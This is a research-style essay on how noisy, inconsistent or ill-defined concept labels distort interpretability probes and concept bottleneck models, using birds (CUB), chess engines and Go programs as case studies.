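On CUB, flipping 10% of the labels lowered task accuracy by 16.6 points, and with 40% flipped the model rarely classified a bird correctly. On AwA2, flipping 30% lowered accuracy by only 9.4 points, but accuracy also fell steeply at higher rates.

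CUB's concept accuracy fell by less, from 96.5% to 85.4%, but the lower score may contain very little information because most attributes are absent from most birds. Koh and colleagues put the ratio of present to absent at about 1 to 9 for the average attribute, so a model that always answered "absent" would score about 90%.

The damage was also concentrated in about 23% of the concepts, which Park and colleagues called susceptible because their accuracy fell by more than the average. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most for identifying the species were all susceptible. Mostly the same concepts were susceptible when Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random flips.

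Park and colleagues suggest that these concepts have more ambiguous meanings. Ambiguity may contribute, but the labels were flipped regardless of meaning, and ambiguity alone would not push accuracy below the 50% expected from random guessing. A simpler explanation is that a model trained on very noisy labels predicts "absent" by default. It would then be right about nearly all the attributes a species lacks but miss many of those it has, which are also the ones that best identify it. Park and colleagues mention that rare concepts may be harder to learn from noisy labels, but they do not test this explanation.

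The flips also damaged the second half of the model. With clean training labels, replacing all the concept predictions with the correct values raised task accuracy to 99.8%. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy reached only 53.1% after the same replacement, because the second half had learned the wrong links between concepts and species.

Van Horn and colleagues found that errors in species labels do little harm, and Park and colleagues likewise found that flipping species labels had little effect. Errors in concept labels do more harm partly because each photograph has 112 concept labels but only one species label. If 10% of species labels are wrong, 90% of the photographs still have the correct species label. The same error rate in concept labels gives each photograph about 11 errors on average, and fewer than one photograph in 100,000 has none.

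The training method matters too. When Park and colleagues trained both halves of the model together, task accuracy at 40% flips was 50.1% instead of 4.0%, but concept accuracy fell to 57.3%. The model could still pass information about the species through its concept scores, even though the scores no longer measured the concepts they were named after. Someone who checked only task accuracy would have missed most of this. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) reports a similar result on other data. With 60% of concept labels corrupted, concept accuracy fell substantially, while task accuracy stayed close to normal in three of four combinations of model and dataset. Wrong labels also did more harm than missing ones, because training can skip a missing label but learns from a wrong one. CUB's format records an omission as "absent", so the model learns from it as if it were correct.

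### Two remedies

Park and colleagues first tried sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights at which small changes hardly affect the error. A model with such weights is less likely to have fitted individual wrong labels. On CUB, the method raised task accuracy by 3.9 points with 20% of labels flipped and by 5.2 points with 30% flipped, but only from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40% flipped. It also added 4.7 points with no labels flipped, so much of the benefit seems to come from better training in general rather than resistance to wrong labels. Accuracy on the susceptible concepts rose by about 4 points at both 20% and 40% flips.

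In the second remedy, applied after training, a user corrects the concepts the model is least certain about, since these tend to be the ones the flips damaged. At 20% flips, five such corrections per photograph raised task accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, while correcting five random concepts raised it to 56.2%. With both remedies and ten corrections, accuracy reached 85.1%. At 40% flips, it reached only 12.4% with the same combination.

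These corrections came from the clean labels, so they represent a user who is never wrong. Park and colleagues also tried deliberately wrong corrections. A few of these did little harm to models trained on clean labels, but even a small number made models trained on flipped labels noticeably worse. The second remedy therefore requires expertise from the user instead of the labeler.

### Mistakes that people repeat

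A novice who mistakes rufous for red will do so repeatedly, whereas random flips affect some photographs and not others. Park and colleagues tried two kinds of patterned flips. One swapped labels within a group such as wing color, and the other flipped neighboring attributes on the list together. At the highest noise level, concept accuracy fell slightly more than with ordinary flips, but the results were otherwise similar. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) used the CUB workers' own confidence ratings, flipping 10% of the labels with the highest rating, 20% of those with the next highest, and so on. On these labels, a modified training objective gave better task accuracy and concept AUC than the standard one. In all these tests, however, the photographs that got wrong labels were still chosen at random, so none of the tests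 reproduces the errors of a labeler who always makes the same mistake.

Real errors can be very one-sided. For *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), volunteers and a reference annotator rated visibility in outdoor images. Where the reference label was "cloudy", 59% of the votes were for "obscured" and only 21% for "cloudy", so a majority vote would usually have produced "obscured". But the volunteers may not have been wrong. When the reference annotator relabeled 232 images three months later, 54% of the exact labels changed, mostly to a neighboring category.

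The most informative test of consistent errors may be a small one in the appendix of the paper by Park and colleagues. They asked ChatGPT which of CUB's attributes each species has, and trained a bottleneck model on its answers. The answers agreed with the voted labels only 21.8% of the time, yet the model reached a task accuracy of 68.5%, 5.8 points below the original. Flipping 20% of the labels at random had lowered accuracy by 24 points. Park and colleagues do not define the agreement score, but it probably counts only attributes marked present, since 21.8% agreement across all yes-or-no answers would be far worse than chance.

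ChatGPT's labels did less damage because they were the same for every photograph of a species, and even a wrong label helps to identify a species if it is applied consistently. As an extreme case, suppose every worker had called blue birds red and red birds blue. A bottleneck model trained on these labels would identify species as well as before, because only the names of the two attributes would have changed, but every explanation that mentioned either color would be false. The drop from 74.3% to 4.0% is therefore weak evidence of what happens when novices replace experts. Unlike random errors, which visibly ruin the model, a shared confusion may change what the concepts mean with almost no loss of task accuracy.

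Probes also differ from bottleneck models in that their labels are used only after the network has been trained, so label errors can mislead the researcher but cannot harm the network. If 40% of labels are flipped at random and one bird in ten has the attribute, the formula from the first section gives a measured AUC of 0.53 for a probe whose true AUC is 0.95. The researcher would probably conclude that the network lacks the concept. If the labelers had instead called every rufous bird red, the probe could score well, and the researcher would report that the network represents "red" without learning whether it distinguishes red from rufous.

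## Chess: labels from engine code, strong players and a beginner

In chess, the whole position is visible and many concepts have exact definitions, so a short program can label millions of positions by the same rule. In a bird photograph, by contrast, a wing may be out of frame, and two workers may disagree about whether the belly is red or rufous. Other chess concepts, such as a well-placed knight, take judgment, and researchers have used players to label those. Chess also has a good measure of a labeler's skill, the Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their results, so a player rated 2100 should score about 99.8% of the points against one rated 1000.

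### Labels written as code

McGrath and colleagues took 93 of the concepts for their AlphaZero probes from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that scores a position by adding up terms its programmers wrote, such as material (the combined value of the pieces), mobility, king safety and threats. It has only 13 of these terms, counting the total, and the 93 concepts are variants of them for one side or one phase of the game. The researchers wrote programs for another 116 concepts, most of them narrower. One program checks for a passed pawn, which no opposing pawn can stop from reaching the last row, and another checks whether a side can take the opponent's queen.

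They ran these programs on the positions from 100,000 recorded games and trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions. Each of AlphaZero's 20 layers has 16,384 activations, and a penalty set most of each probe's weights to zero, so the probe had to rely on a small fraction of them. Besides the probes on the raw board, they trained probes to predict random numbers, to check whether the method could fit anything.

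Code applies a rule consistently, but a programmer chooses the rule. In this study, a knight fork requires a knight that attacks two pieces worth more than itself. Many players would also call it a fork when a knight attacks two undefended bishops, but the program labels that position negative. Code can also contain mistakes. A side has doubled pawns when two of its pawns stand on the same file (column), but the published description refers to files with "one or more pawns", which fits nearly every position. This is probably a slip in the description. If the code had contained the same mistake, every label for the concept would have followed the wrong rule, and there was no second labeler whose disagreement could have revealed it.

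### What the probes found and missed

For concepts that are numbers rather than yes-or-no answers, McGrath and colleagues report r², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the variance of the labels. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For Stockfish's total score, r² was above 0.75 after ten layers. AlphaZero never saw a human game or a Stockfish score, so the match can't come from labels leaking into its training. A second training run gave similar results.

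A few probes scored close to zero in every layer, and a disproportionate number of the poor results concerned pawns. One poorly predicted concept is the number of a side's pawns on the same color of square as its bishop. Players learn early that such pawns get in the bishop's way, and Stockfish subtracts points for them. Stockfish counts the pawns correctly, so label errors are an unlikely cause. McGrath and colleagues suspect the probe, since pawns are spread over many squares and the probe's sparsity penalty may have kept it from using enough activations to count them.

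The definition may also be at fault. The count applies only when a side has exactly one bishop, so the program must return another value, perhaps zero, in all other positions. A network could represent the pawns that block a bishop without containing anything that varies with this number.

Threats, Stockfish's material term and imbalance (a comparison of the kinds of pieces each side has) were easy to predict from an early layer of the trained network and much harder to predict from later ones. But the difference in material under the beginner's textbook count, in which a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, became easier to predict with depth. Someone who labeled positions with Stockfish's formula might have concluded that AlphaZero's late layers contain less information about material than its early ones, while someone who used the beginner's count would have concluded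 that they contain more.

"Threats" is a harder label to interpret because it combines which threats exist and how much each is worth. The probes for it did relatively poorly, but probes for two specific threats, taking the queen and giving checkmate on the next move, did well. McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero does compute threats, but either values them differently from Stockfish or stores them in a form that a sparse linear probe misses. With only the combined label, they could not have ruled out that AlphaZero doesn't compute threats at all.

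The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of who is winning from six of the Stockfish terms. The threats term helped from about 32,000 training steps onward (out of a million), even though late layers carried less linear information about threats. Imbalance contributed almost nothing. So we can't tell whether a concept matters for the output just from its fading in late layers.

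### Twelve positions with a queen to take

McGrath and colleagues looked at the most extreme 0.05% of the probe's errors, only about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. Among these they found the 12 positions described earlier, in which the probe overrated White and White could take Black's queen.

A simplified example shows how a correct label can produce such an error. Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's queen, and White can recapture. By the textbook count White is 9 points behind, although White's next move will level the material. Stockfish's formula can leave such captures to the engine's search, so it rates White's position as terrible, and that rating becomes the label. If AlphaZero's activations reflect the coming capture, the probe will predict a better score for White, and the difference will count as the probe's error.

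The probe's imperfection can't fully explain these errors. An imperfect probe tends to predict values closer to the average than the true ones, so it would overrate White in any position with a terrible score. But the researchers found other groups of positions with extreme scores and no such errors. Coincidence is even less likely. Even if White could take a queen in half of all positions, which is far more often than in real games, 12 out of 12 would happen only once in 4,096 tries. The researchers also hadn't searched for a striking case, since this was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they examined.

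Anyone who knows the rules can see that a queen is under attack, so it took little skill to notice what the 12 positions had in common. It also helped that "can capture queen" was already on the researchers' list. If the positions had shared a subtler property, such as a long-term weakness around the king, a weak player would probably have dismissed the errors as noise. Examining a probe's worst errors is a good way to find what a label leaves out, but only if the examiner can recognize it.

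A strong player can also describe things that nobody has programmed. Before seeing the probe results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, looked through samples of 100 games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought that the network first improved at judging material and then at king safety, which roughly agrees with the order in which these terms began to predict its evaluations. He also thought that the version after 128,000 steps was much better at telling which attacks would succeed than the version after 64,000. The closest concepts on the list are king safety and a threat of immediate checkmate, and neither covers whether an attack will succeed.

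The labels probably miss much more than this one example suggests. McGrath and colleagues also split each layer's activations into 36 components without using labels, for a total of 720. One component tracked how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, but most components in the later layers remained unexplained.

### The Strategic Test Suite

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used positions that people had chosen to study concepts that are harder to program. They probed an 18-layer network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Most of their labels came from the six themes in the table below, which are part of the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions in 15 themes. A knight outpost is a square deep in the opponent's territory from which the opponent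 cannot easily drive the knight away.

A second dataset uses positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row and so makes memorized openings useless. Players rated above 2200 labeled 240 of these positions, 40 for each concept. The table gives the accuracy of a sparse linear probe, the best of the three kinds of probe.

| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
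|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Center control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Pawn play in the center | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

Accuracy also depended on depth, reaching 85% in layers 2 to 5 and typically falling to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent chess much as people do, while the deeper ones drift toward "alien representations". They also conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns to recognize concepts.

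Both conclusions depend on what the labels mean. The paper describes the Strategic Test Suite as curated by experts. Swaminathan Natarajan and Dann Corbit created it around 2008 to help programmers evaluate their chess engines, according to jomega in *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*. Natarajan picked the positions as a hobby, though, and Corbit checked them with engines. For the knight theme, 100 of about 190 candidates passed this check, as Natarajan, posting as swami (2009), reports in *STS (v3.0)*. At least two engines had to agree on the best move after nearly six hours of analysis, and that move had to be clearly better than the second-best.

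Most of the positions in the knight theme came from games between engines. In *'STS' Test Suite (v2.0)*, an earlier forum discussion, Natarajan says he struggled to find good examples in grandmasters' games but easily found many in games played by the engine Rybka. Another participant objected that he was screening the positions backward, because the best move in a truly strategic position is usually only a little better than the alternatives, and a large margin suggests a tactical trick. Natarajan conceded that some of his positions were tactical. The labels that Lomasov and colleagues treat as human concepts are therefore one enthusiast's categories, applied to examples that engines largely supplied and filtered.

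More importantly, the labels describe the best move rather than the position. The 100 positions in the knight theme, "Knight Outposts/Centralization/Repositioning", have in common that the best move is a knight move. In six of them, the knight retreats to its own back row, far from any outpost. Natarajan, posting as Swaminathan (2010), defines center control in *STS (v12.0)* as moving a piece other than a pawn into the center. A player who labeled positions for "center control" without reading this definition would probably count central pawns, and would therefore disagree with the suite on many positions.

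### Why accuracy falls in the deep layers

Because the labels describe moves, the fall with depth may have a simpler explanation. The network's input is a text description of the position followed by a move. Lomasov and colleagues gave it the move that the network preferred, and their two linear probes used only the activations at that move's place in the text. A network this strong will often prefer the move that the suite lists as the solution. A probe could then separate "advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn" from "knight outposts" just by detecting what kind of move it was.

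Information about the kind of move would be easiest to find near the input. Later layers have to turn it into an estimate of how good the move is, and they may discard it. A probe trained on the raw text of the position and move would show how much of the 85% required no computation by the network. The study has no such control, although McGrath and colleagues had used one for AlphaZero.

Small samples also make the results less certain. Each theme has 100 standard positions, and the researchers held out a fifth at a time for testing, which left about 80 positive examples to fit a linear probe with 1,024 weights. With 40 positive and 40 negative Chess960 positions, an accuracy of 75% would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points. The third kind of probe, a small neural network, used the activations from the whole text. It could have used only those from the move and matched logistic regression,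 one of the two linear methods. On standard chess it scored 12 to 17 points lower, so it was probably too hard to train on so few positions. Its accuracy also fell with depth, but this is weak evidence that the concepts disappear from the rest of the text as well.

Some of the negatives may also be mislabeled. Lomasov and colleagues don't explain how they chose the positions without a concept, but they probably took them from the suite's other themes. Natarajan chose those positions for a different reason and never checked them for, say, knight outposts, so some may well contain one. Suppose 30% of the negatives do. The formula from the first section also holds for accuracy when there are as many positives as negatives, so a probe that is right 95% of the time would have a measured accuracy of 0.7 × 95% + 15%, or 81.5%. That is close to the results for the early layers.

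But hidden positives of this kind cannot explain the fall. The labels are the same at every layer, so if the errors are unrelated to the probe's score, they shrink the differences between layers instead of creating them. The fall is therefore probably real, but it is unclear whether the network discards human concepts or finishes using them, as McGrath and colleagues suggested for threats. To find out, researchers could change the activations along a concept vector in an early layer and see whether the network's estimate for the move changes.

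Chess players can also have words for how late layers change. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies Leela Chess Zero, an engine trained like AlphaZero. The researchers converted each layer's activations into a choice of move and found puzzles that a middle layer solved but the full network got wrong. The late layers gave more weight to safe concepts and less to aggressive ones. When the researchers pushed the activations against this preference, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. At least in this network, "too cautious" describes the late layers better than "alien" does, and the intervention provides evidence that these concepts affect the output.

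### When the labelers change along with the positions

Lomasov and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on Chess960 as 10–20%, but across their six concepts and three kinds of probe it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. All 18 comparisons show a loss, so chance probably doesn't explain it, but memorization is only one of the other possible explanations.

This comparison changed the labelers along with the positions, just as the scene experiment changed the photographs along with the label set. Natarajan and Corbit grouped the standard positions by their best moves, while the players rated above 2200 picked Chess960 positions that clearly showed each concept. If these players took "knight outpost" literally, a probe trained on Natarajan's mixture of outposts and retreats would do worse on their positions, even if the network handled both kinds of chess equally well. Knight outposts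 did show the largest drop in performance with both linear probes, though with one of them the drop for pawn play in the center was almost as large.

A fairer test would have the same players label both sets of positions from the same written definitions, and would use the same number of training examples for each set. Probes trained only on Chess960 did worse than probes trained on standard chess for three of the six concepts in the table, but this may be because they had fewer training examples.

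### Three players, one average

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing strong and weak labelers. The researchers first extracted features from Leela Chess Zero without labels and then asked people what the features meant, which is the reverse of the order in a probing study. To extract the features, they trained simpler substitutes for the two kinds of block in the network. Transcoders imitate the blocks that process each square separately, and Lorsas imitate the attention blocks, which pass information between squares. Each substitute has 16,384 features per layer, of which only 30 are active on any square.

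Three players then scored a selection of features from 1 to 5 for how consistent the pattern was across the positions that activated a feature, and for how complex it seemed. The players had chess ratings above 2100, 2000 and 1000, so the third was close to a beginner. They also scored the network's ordinary neurons in the same way for comparison.

| What the players scored | Consistency | Complexity |
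|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Ordinary neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

Lin and colleagues kept the comparison blind by hiding the squares that a Lorsa feature drew information from, which may have lowered the feature's consistency score.

We expect a player's rating to affect these scores, because a feature that responds to a rare tactic looks random to someone who doesn't know the tactic. But the paper and its appendix give only averages over the three players, so we can't tell whether rating mattered. An average of 4.15 could mean that all three gave about 4.15, or that the two strong players gave 4.7 and the beginner 3.05. Even with separate scores, one beginner would not be enough to distinguish the effect of skill from that person's habits.

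Even the strongest labeler, rated above 2100, was weaker than Leela's network, which won all five of their games without searching ahead. In one position from the appendix, the network correctly chose a knight sacrifice. Lin and colleagues say this player might well have missed it and played a natural developing move instead. If some features respond to such ideas, all three players may have marked them as inconsistent.

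### Checking a name with a rule

Besides using the players' impressions, Lin and colleagues wrote down an interpretation for each of a selection of features, turned it into a rule and compared the rule with the feature's activations. Precision is the share of squares activating the feature that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule that activate the feature.

| Interpretation of the feature | Precision | Recall |
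|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares a bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Check that forces the loss of a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Opponent's queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Squares of the same color as one's own king | 100% | 8.6% |

The rules fit the simple features almost perfectly and the tactical ones much less well. Low recall usually means that the name is too broad, and Lin and colleagues likewise attribute it to rules that are coarser than the network's distinctions. The feature for checkmate threats responds to only a tenth of the squares that fit its description, so it probably marks a particular kind of threat that the researchers did not describe. This is a definition mismatch, even though the labelers saw the feature's activations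 before they named it. The last row shows why precision needs a baseline. Half of all squares have the same color as the king's, so a feature unrelated to color would still have a precision of about 50%.

The same method could test the effect of skill directly. A beginner and a master could each study the positions that activate a feature and write a rule for it, and a program could then measure how accurately each rule predicts the feature's activations on new positions. No expert would have to decide which interpretation was right. With enough players at each level, the test would also show which kinds of features require a strong labeler and which, like "opponent's knight", a beginner should label as well as a master.

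Written comments from players of different strengths are another possible source of labels. In 2018, Harsh Jhamtani and colleagues built a dataset of chess moves paired with comments from a web forum. Comparing labelers by skill would require the commenters' ratings and comments from strong and weak players on the same positions. A beginner may not mention a pin, an attack on a piece that shields a more valuable one, because he hasn't noticed it, and a master may leave it out because it is obvious. A researcher who treats unmentioned concepts as absent would wrongly label the position as having no pin in both cases.

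## Go: terms taken from volunteer reviewers' comments

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used players' comments as labels for positions in the board game Go. A position counted as a positive example of a wall if the reviewer's comment contained the word "wall", and as a negative example if it didn't. This gave them far more labels than they could have paid players to write. But the reviewers were trying to teach someone, so they didn't try to mention everything on the board.

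In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one color joined along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. An eye is an empty space that a group encloses, and a group with two eyes is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

### The comments and the rules

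The comments came from the Go Teaching Ladder, a free service that ran from 1994 to 2016. Players sent in their games, and volunteers commented on individual moves. The volunteers ranged from amateurs to professionals and had to outrank the player they were helping. Tomlin and colleagues collected about 10,000 games and focused on the 9,524 played on full-size boards. Those games have 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

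They took the 30 terms in an online glossary of Go that occur most often in the comments. They added 60 control words to see whether probes could predict just any word. Half of these were the most common words in the comments, such as "the" and "is", and the other half, such as "hope" and "exchange", were about as common as the Go terms.

They also wrote rules that detect four patterns directly on the board:

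- An eye is a connected empty area enclosed entirely by stones of one color. A large closed territory therefore counts, but an eye with a dead enemy stone inside it doesn't.
- A wall is an unbroken line of at least four stones of one color.
- A cut is a move that stops the opponent from joining two groups on the next turn. The cutting stones must have at least two liberties.
- A ladder is a zigzag chase in which every move threatens capture and the fleeing side can only extend. The rule marks a move if it takes a group from one liberty to exactly two.

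Tomlin and colleagues probed two networks. They trained the first on 228,000 games to imitate the players' moves, and it reached the level of a good amateur. The second, ELF OpenGo, is much stronger and learned by playing against itself. For each label, they trained a separate logistic regression probe on the raw board and on each layer of each network. They evaluated the probes with tenfold cross-validation and reported the average AUC for the best layer.

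### What the probes found

| Label | Rough meaning | AUC, imitation network | AUC, ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| pincer | attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| joseki | standard sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ko | repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| wall | line of stones | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| atari | threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| eye | enclosed empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
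| overplay | overly aggressive move | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| cut | move that keeps two groups apart | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| me | another word for eye | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| up | toward the center | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Average of the 30 terms | | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Average of the four rules | | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the control words. They were also easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. Probes generally predicted the terms best from later layers and the rule-based patterns best from earlier ones. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that the networks encode high-level abstractions similar to those in the comments, and they attribute most of the gap between 0.70 and 0.98 to noise in natural language.

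Some of that noise comes from words with more than one meaning. "Me" is a Japanese word for an eye, but in an English comment it is usually a pronoun, as in "it seems to me". A program that searches for the word would miss the difference, which any Go player would notice. "Up", "down", "point" and "force" have the same problem. The program also ignores negation, so a comment that a group lacks an eye counts as a positive example of "eye".

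The high scores also need caution. The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, and in ELF OpenGo only "pincer" scored higher. Tomlin and colleagues suspect that the word tends to appear with certain Go concepts. The stage of the game may also help the probes, since joseki and pincers belong mainly to the opening. If every mention of "joseki" fell in the first quarter of the comments, a probe that detected only whether the opening was over would score about 0.88. Stage can't explain everything, because a probe can already count stones on the raw board, yet most terms were easier to predict from later layers. But the paper's tables give only the best layer's score, so they don't show how much the network added.

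### What reviewers leave out

Tomlin and colleagues point out that comments often leave out atari and eyes because they are already obvious to the reviewer and the players. The crowd workers who labeled birds, by contrast, may have missed colors they didn't know.

The formula from the first section shows how much missing mentions lower a probe's measured AUC. Suppose 500 of 1,000 positions contain a wall, and reviewers mention it in 100 of those 500. All 100 labeled positives are correct, so *a* = 0. But 400 of the 900 labeled negatives also contain a wall, so *b* = 0.44. If the reviewers chose at random which walls to mention, a probe with a true AUC of 0.98 would have a measured AUC of 0.56 × 0.98 + 0.22, or about 0.77, and a perfect probe would have a measured AUC of 0.78.

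In practice, reviewers mention patterns less often than this. The most common Go terms each appear in a little over 15,000 comments, roughly 3% of the total. If half the positions contained walls, reviewers would be mentioning about one wall in 15, but the measured AUC would only fall from 0.77 to 0.75. How common the pattern is affects the score more. Omissions hardly change the score for a rare pattern, as with the striped wings in the first section, but if a pattern occurs in 90% of positions and 3% of comments mention it, the measured AUC is 0.55. So "pincer" may have scored higher than "eye" partly because pincers are rarer, and not because the networks represent them better.

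Reviewers also mention patterns that aren't on the board, such as the wall that a better move would have built. If they do this in 50 of the 500 positions without a wall, a third of the labeled positives are wrong, and the measured AUC falls from 0.77 to 0.59. Random errors at a plausible rate could therefore account for nearly the whole gap between the terms and the rules.

"Cut", "eye" and "wall" each have both a rule and a keyword, so we can compare two labelers on the same networks and games. The keywords scored between 0.64 and 0.74. The rules for these three terms must have averaged above 0.96, since the fourth rule, for ladders, had by far the lowest score. This is closer to a controlled comparison than was possible with the scene photographs, but the tasks may have differed in difficulty, because the rules for cuts and ladders mark particular points on the board, while a comment applies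 to the whole position.

### Probes for what is worth mentioning

Reviewers don't choose at random what to mention. The Go Teaching Ladder asked players to send in close games and fights they hadn't understood, and told them the reviewer could point out their mistakes. Reviewers are therefore much more likely to comment on an eye that decides whether a group survives than on one in a group that nobody is attacking.

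Suppose again that 500 of 1,000 positions contain an eye, and that reviewers mention the eye in exactly the 100 positions where it belongs to a group in danger. A probe that detects every eye gets an AUC of 0.78 when scored against the comments. A probe that detects only the eyes of endangered groups gets an AUC of 1 against the comments, but 0.60 when scored on whether the position contains an eye. Training on the comments favors the second probe, and a researcher would call its concept vector "eye".

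The high score of "eye" in ELF OpenGo may be a sign of this. If nine positions out of ten have eyes on the board, which seems possible once the opening is over, and reviewers mention eyes at random in those positions, even a perfect eye detector would score about 0.55. The probe scored 0.73, so it would have to be using something else that predicts when reviewers mention eyes, such as danger to a group or the stage of the game.

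This would also help explain why the terms are easier to predict from later layers. Whether an area is enclosed depends on a few nearby stones, but whether a group is in danger may depend on a fight across half the board, which takes a network more layers to compute. Tomlin and colleagues are probably right that the comments reflect something more abstract than the rules do, but it need not be what the terms name.

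Comments usually concern the move just played. ELF OpenGo receives several previous positions as input, from which it can identify the new stone, while the imitation network receives only the current position. This may explain why "overplay", which describes a move rather than a shape, scored 0.70 in ELF OpenGo and 0.64 in the imitation network. Tomlin and colleagues mention playing strength as a possible reason for the gap but do not confirm it.

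Pairs of nearly identical positions could separate a pattern from whatever makes reviewers mention it. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ only in the location of one stone. A certain move gives atari in the first position but not in the second. They tested LoGos, a language model that recommends and explains Go moves, after training it further on the Go Teaching Ladder comments. LoGos judged the move correctly in both positions for only 14.6% of pairs, and said it gave atari in both for 58.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model recognizes groups with few liberties but doesn't reliably work out whether exactly one is left.

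They tested the model's written answers, not its activations. The same pairs would also work for testing a probe, since a probe that had learned to detect whether there is a fight would give both positions nearly the same score.

Chen and colleagues labeled moves with pattern-matching rules instead of the reviewers' words, which avoids the reviewers' omissions but creates new ones. Their program gives each move only the first term that fits, and it checks for atari first, so a move that connects two groups and also gives atari isn't labeled as a connection.

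### What the 30 terms exclude

"Ladder" is not among the 30 terms, although it is one of the first tactics a beginner learns. Neither is "tesuji" (a clever tactical move), and the list has "alive" but not "dead". Choosing terms by frequency makes sense, since a probe needs plenty of positive examples. But it tends to drop the names of rare patterns, which are the ones that omissions would harm least. (A researcher need not start from a word list at all: Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, have language models propose the patterns.)

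Ladders did have a rule, and Tomlin and colleagues connect its low score with the well-known trouble Go programs have with ladders. I think the rule's definition makes that link hard to establish. Programs go wrong because a ladder can run across the whole board, and a single stone in its path can let the fleeing group escape. The rule only counts the liberties a group will have after one move, so it also marks many escapes that no player would call a ladder.

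The early 2023 blog post *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* tested the harder question on Leela Zero, another program that learned from self-play, and got a different result. It looked for the parts of the network that cause the program to detect a stone in a ladder's path, and found that one channel (a set of activations with one value for each point on the board) was overwhelmingly important. This channel appeared about as early in the network as possible.

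David Wu, who created the Go program KataGo, commented on that post that a network probably doesn't count liberties the way a beginner does. He expects it to track what he calls "fighting liberties", the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group. For example, a group with two liberties has three fighting liberties if the opponent must make a connecting move before safely filling one of them. If Wu is right, a probe trained on the textbook count would use a different definition from the network's, and it would take a strong player to suggest a better label. This is only his expectation, which a probe for fighting liberties could test. Fighting liberties would be hard to program, though, because the count can change with what each side is trying to achieve.

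### Could the study be split by reviewers' rank?

Tomlin and colleagues did not compare strong reviewers with weak ones, but a researcher could do so using the same source. According to the Go Teaching Ladder's *On this site*, the archive lists the reviewer's rank and both players' ranks for every review. Go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upward. The service's *Review Contest* sorted reviewers into dan, single-digit kyu and double-digit kyu, which would be a reasonable split. The researcher would probably need to get the ranks from the game files, since the code that AndreHe02 published in *go-probe* reduces those files to pairs of a board and a comment.

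Simply splitting the comments by reviewer rank would be misleading, however, because it would also change the positions and the audience. The Go Teaching Ladder assigned each player a reviewer roughly five stones stronger, where one stone is about one rank, so strong reviewers mostly commented on the games of fairly strong players. The same reviewer might explain an atari to a player ranked 20 kyu but not to one ranked 2 kyu. A fairer test would compare reviewers of different ranks who commented on games between players of the same rank. Few of those reviewers would be real novices, because the service usually didn't assign reviewers weaker than 15 kyu.

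The archive may hold even better data, because reviewers ranked 7 kyu or weaker could submit their own reviews for a stronger player to check. Each checked review would have comments on the same game from two labelers of different skill, with the stronger correcting the weaker. I don't know how many of these exist, and the labels wouldn't be independent, since the second reviewer could see the first one's comments. But the second reviewer's comments would show directly what the weaker player got wrong or left out.

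### Circular groups

Even the strongest reviewers could only label what came up in the games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is typically over 99% for most of the game, often until a move before the capture.

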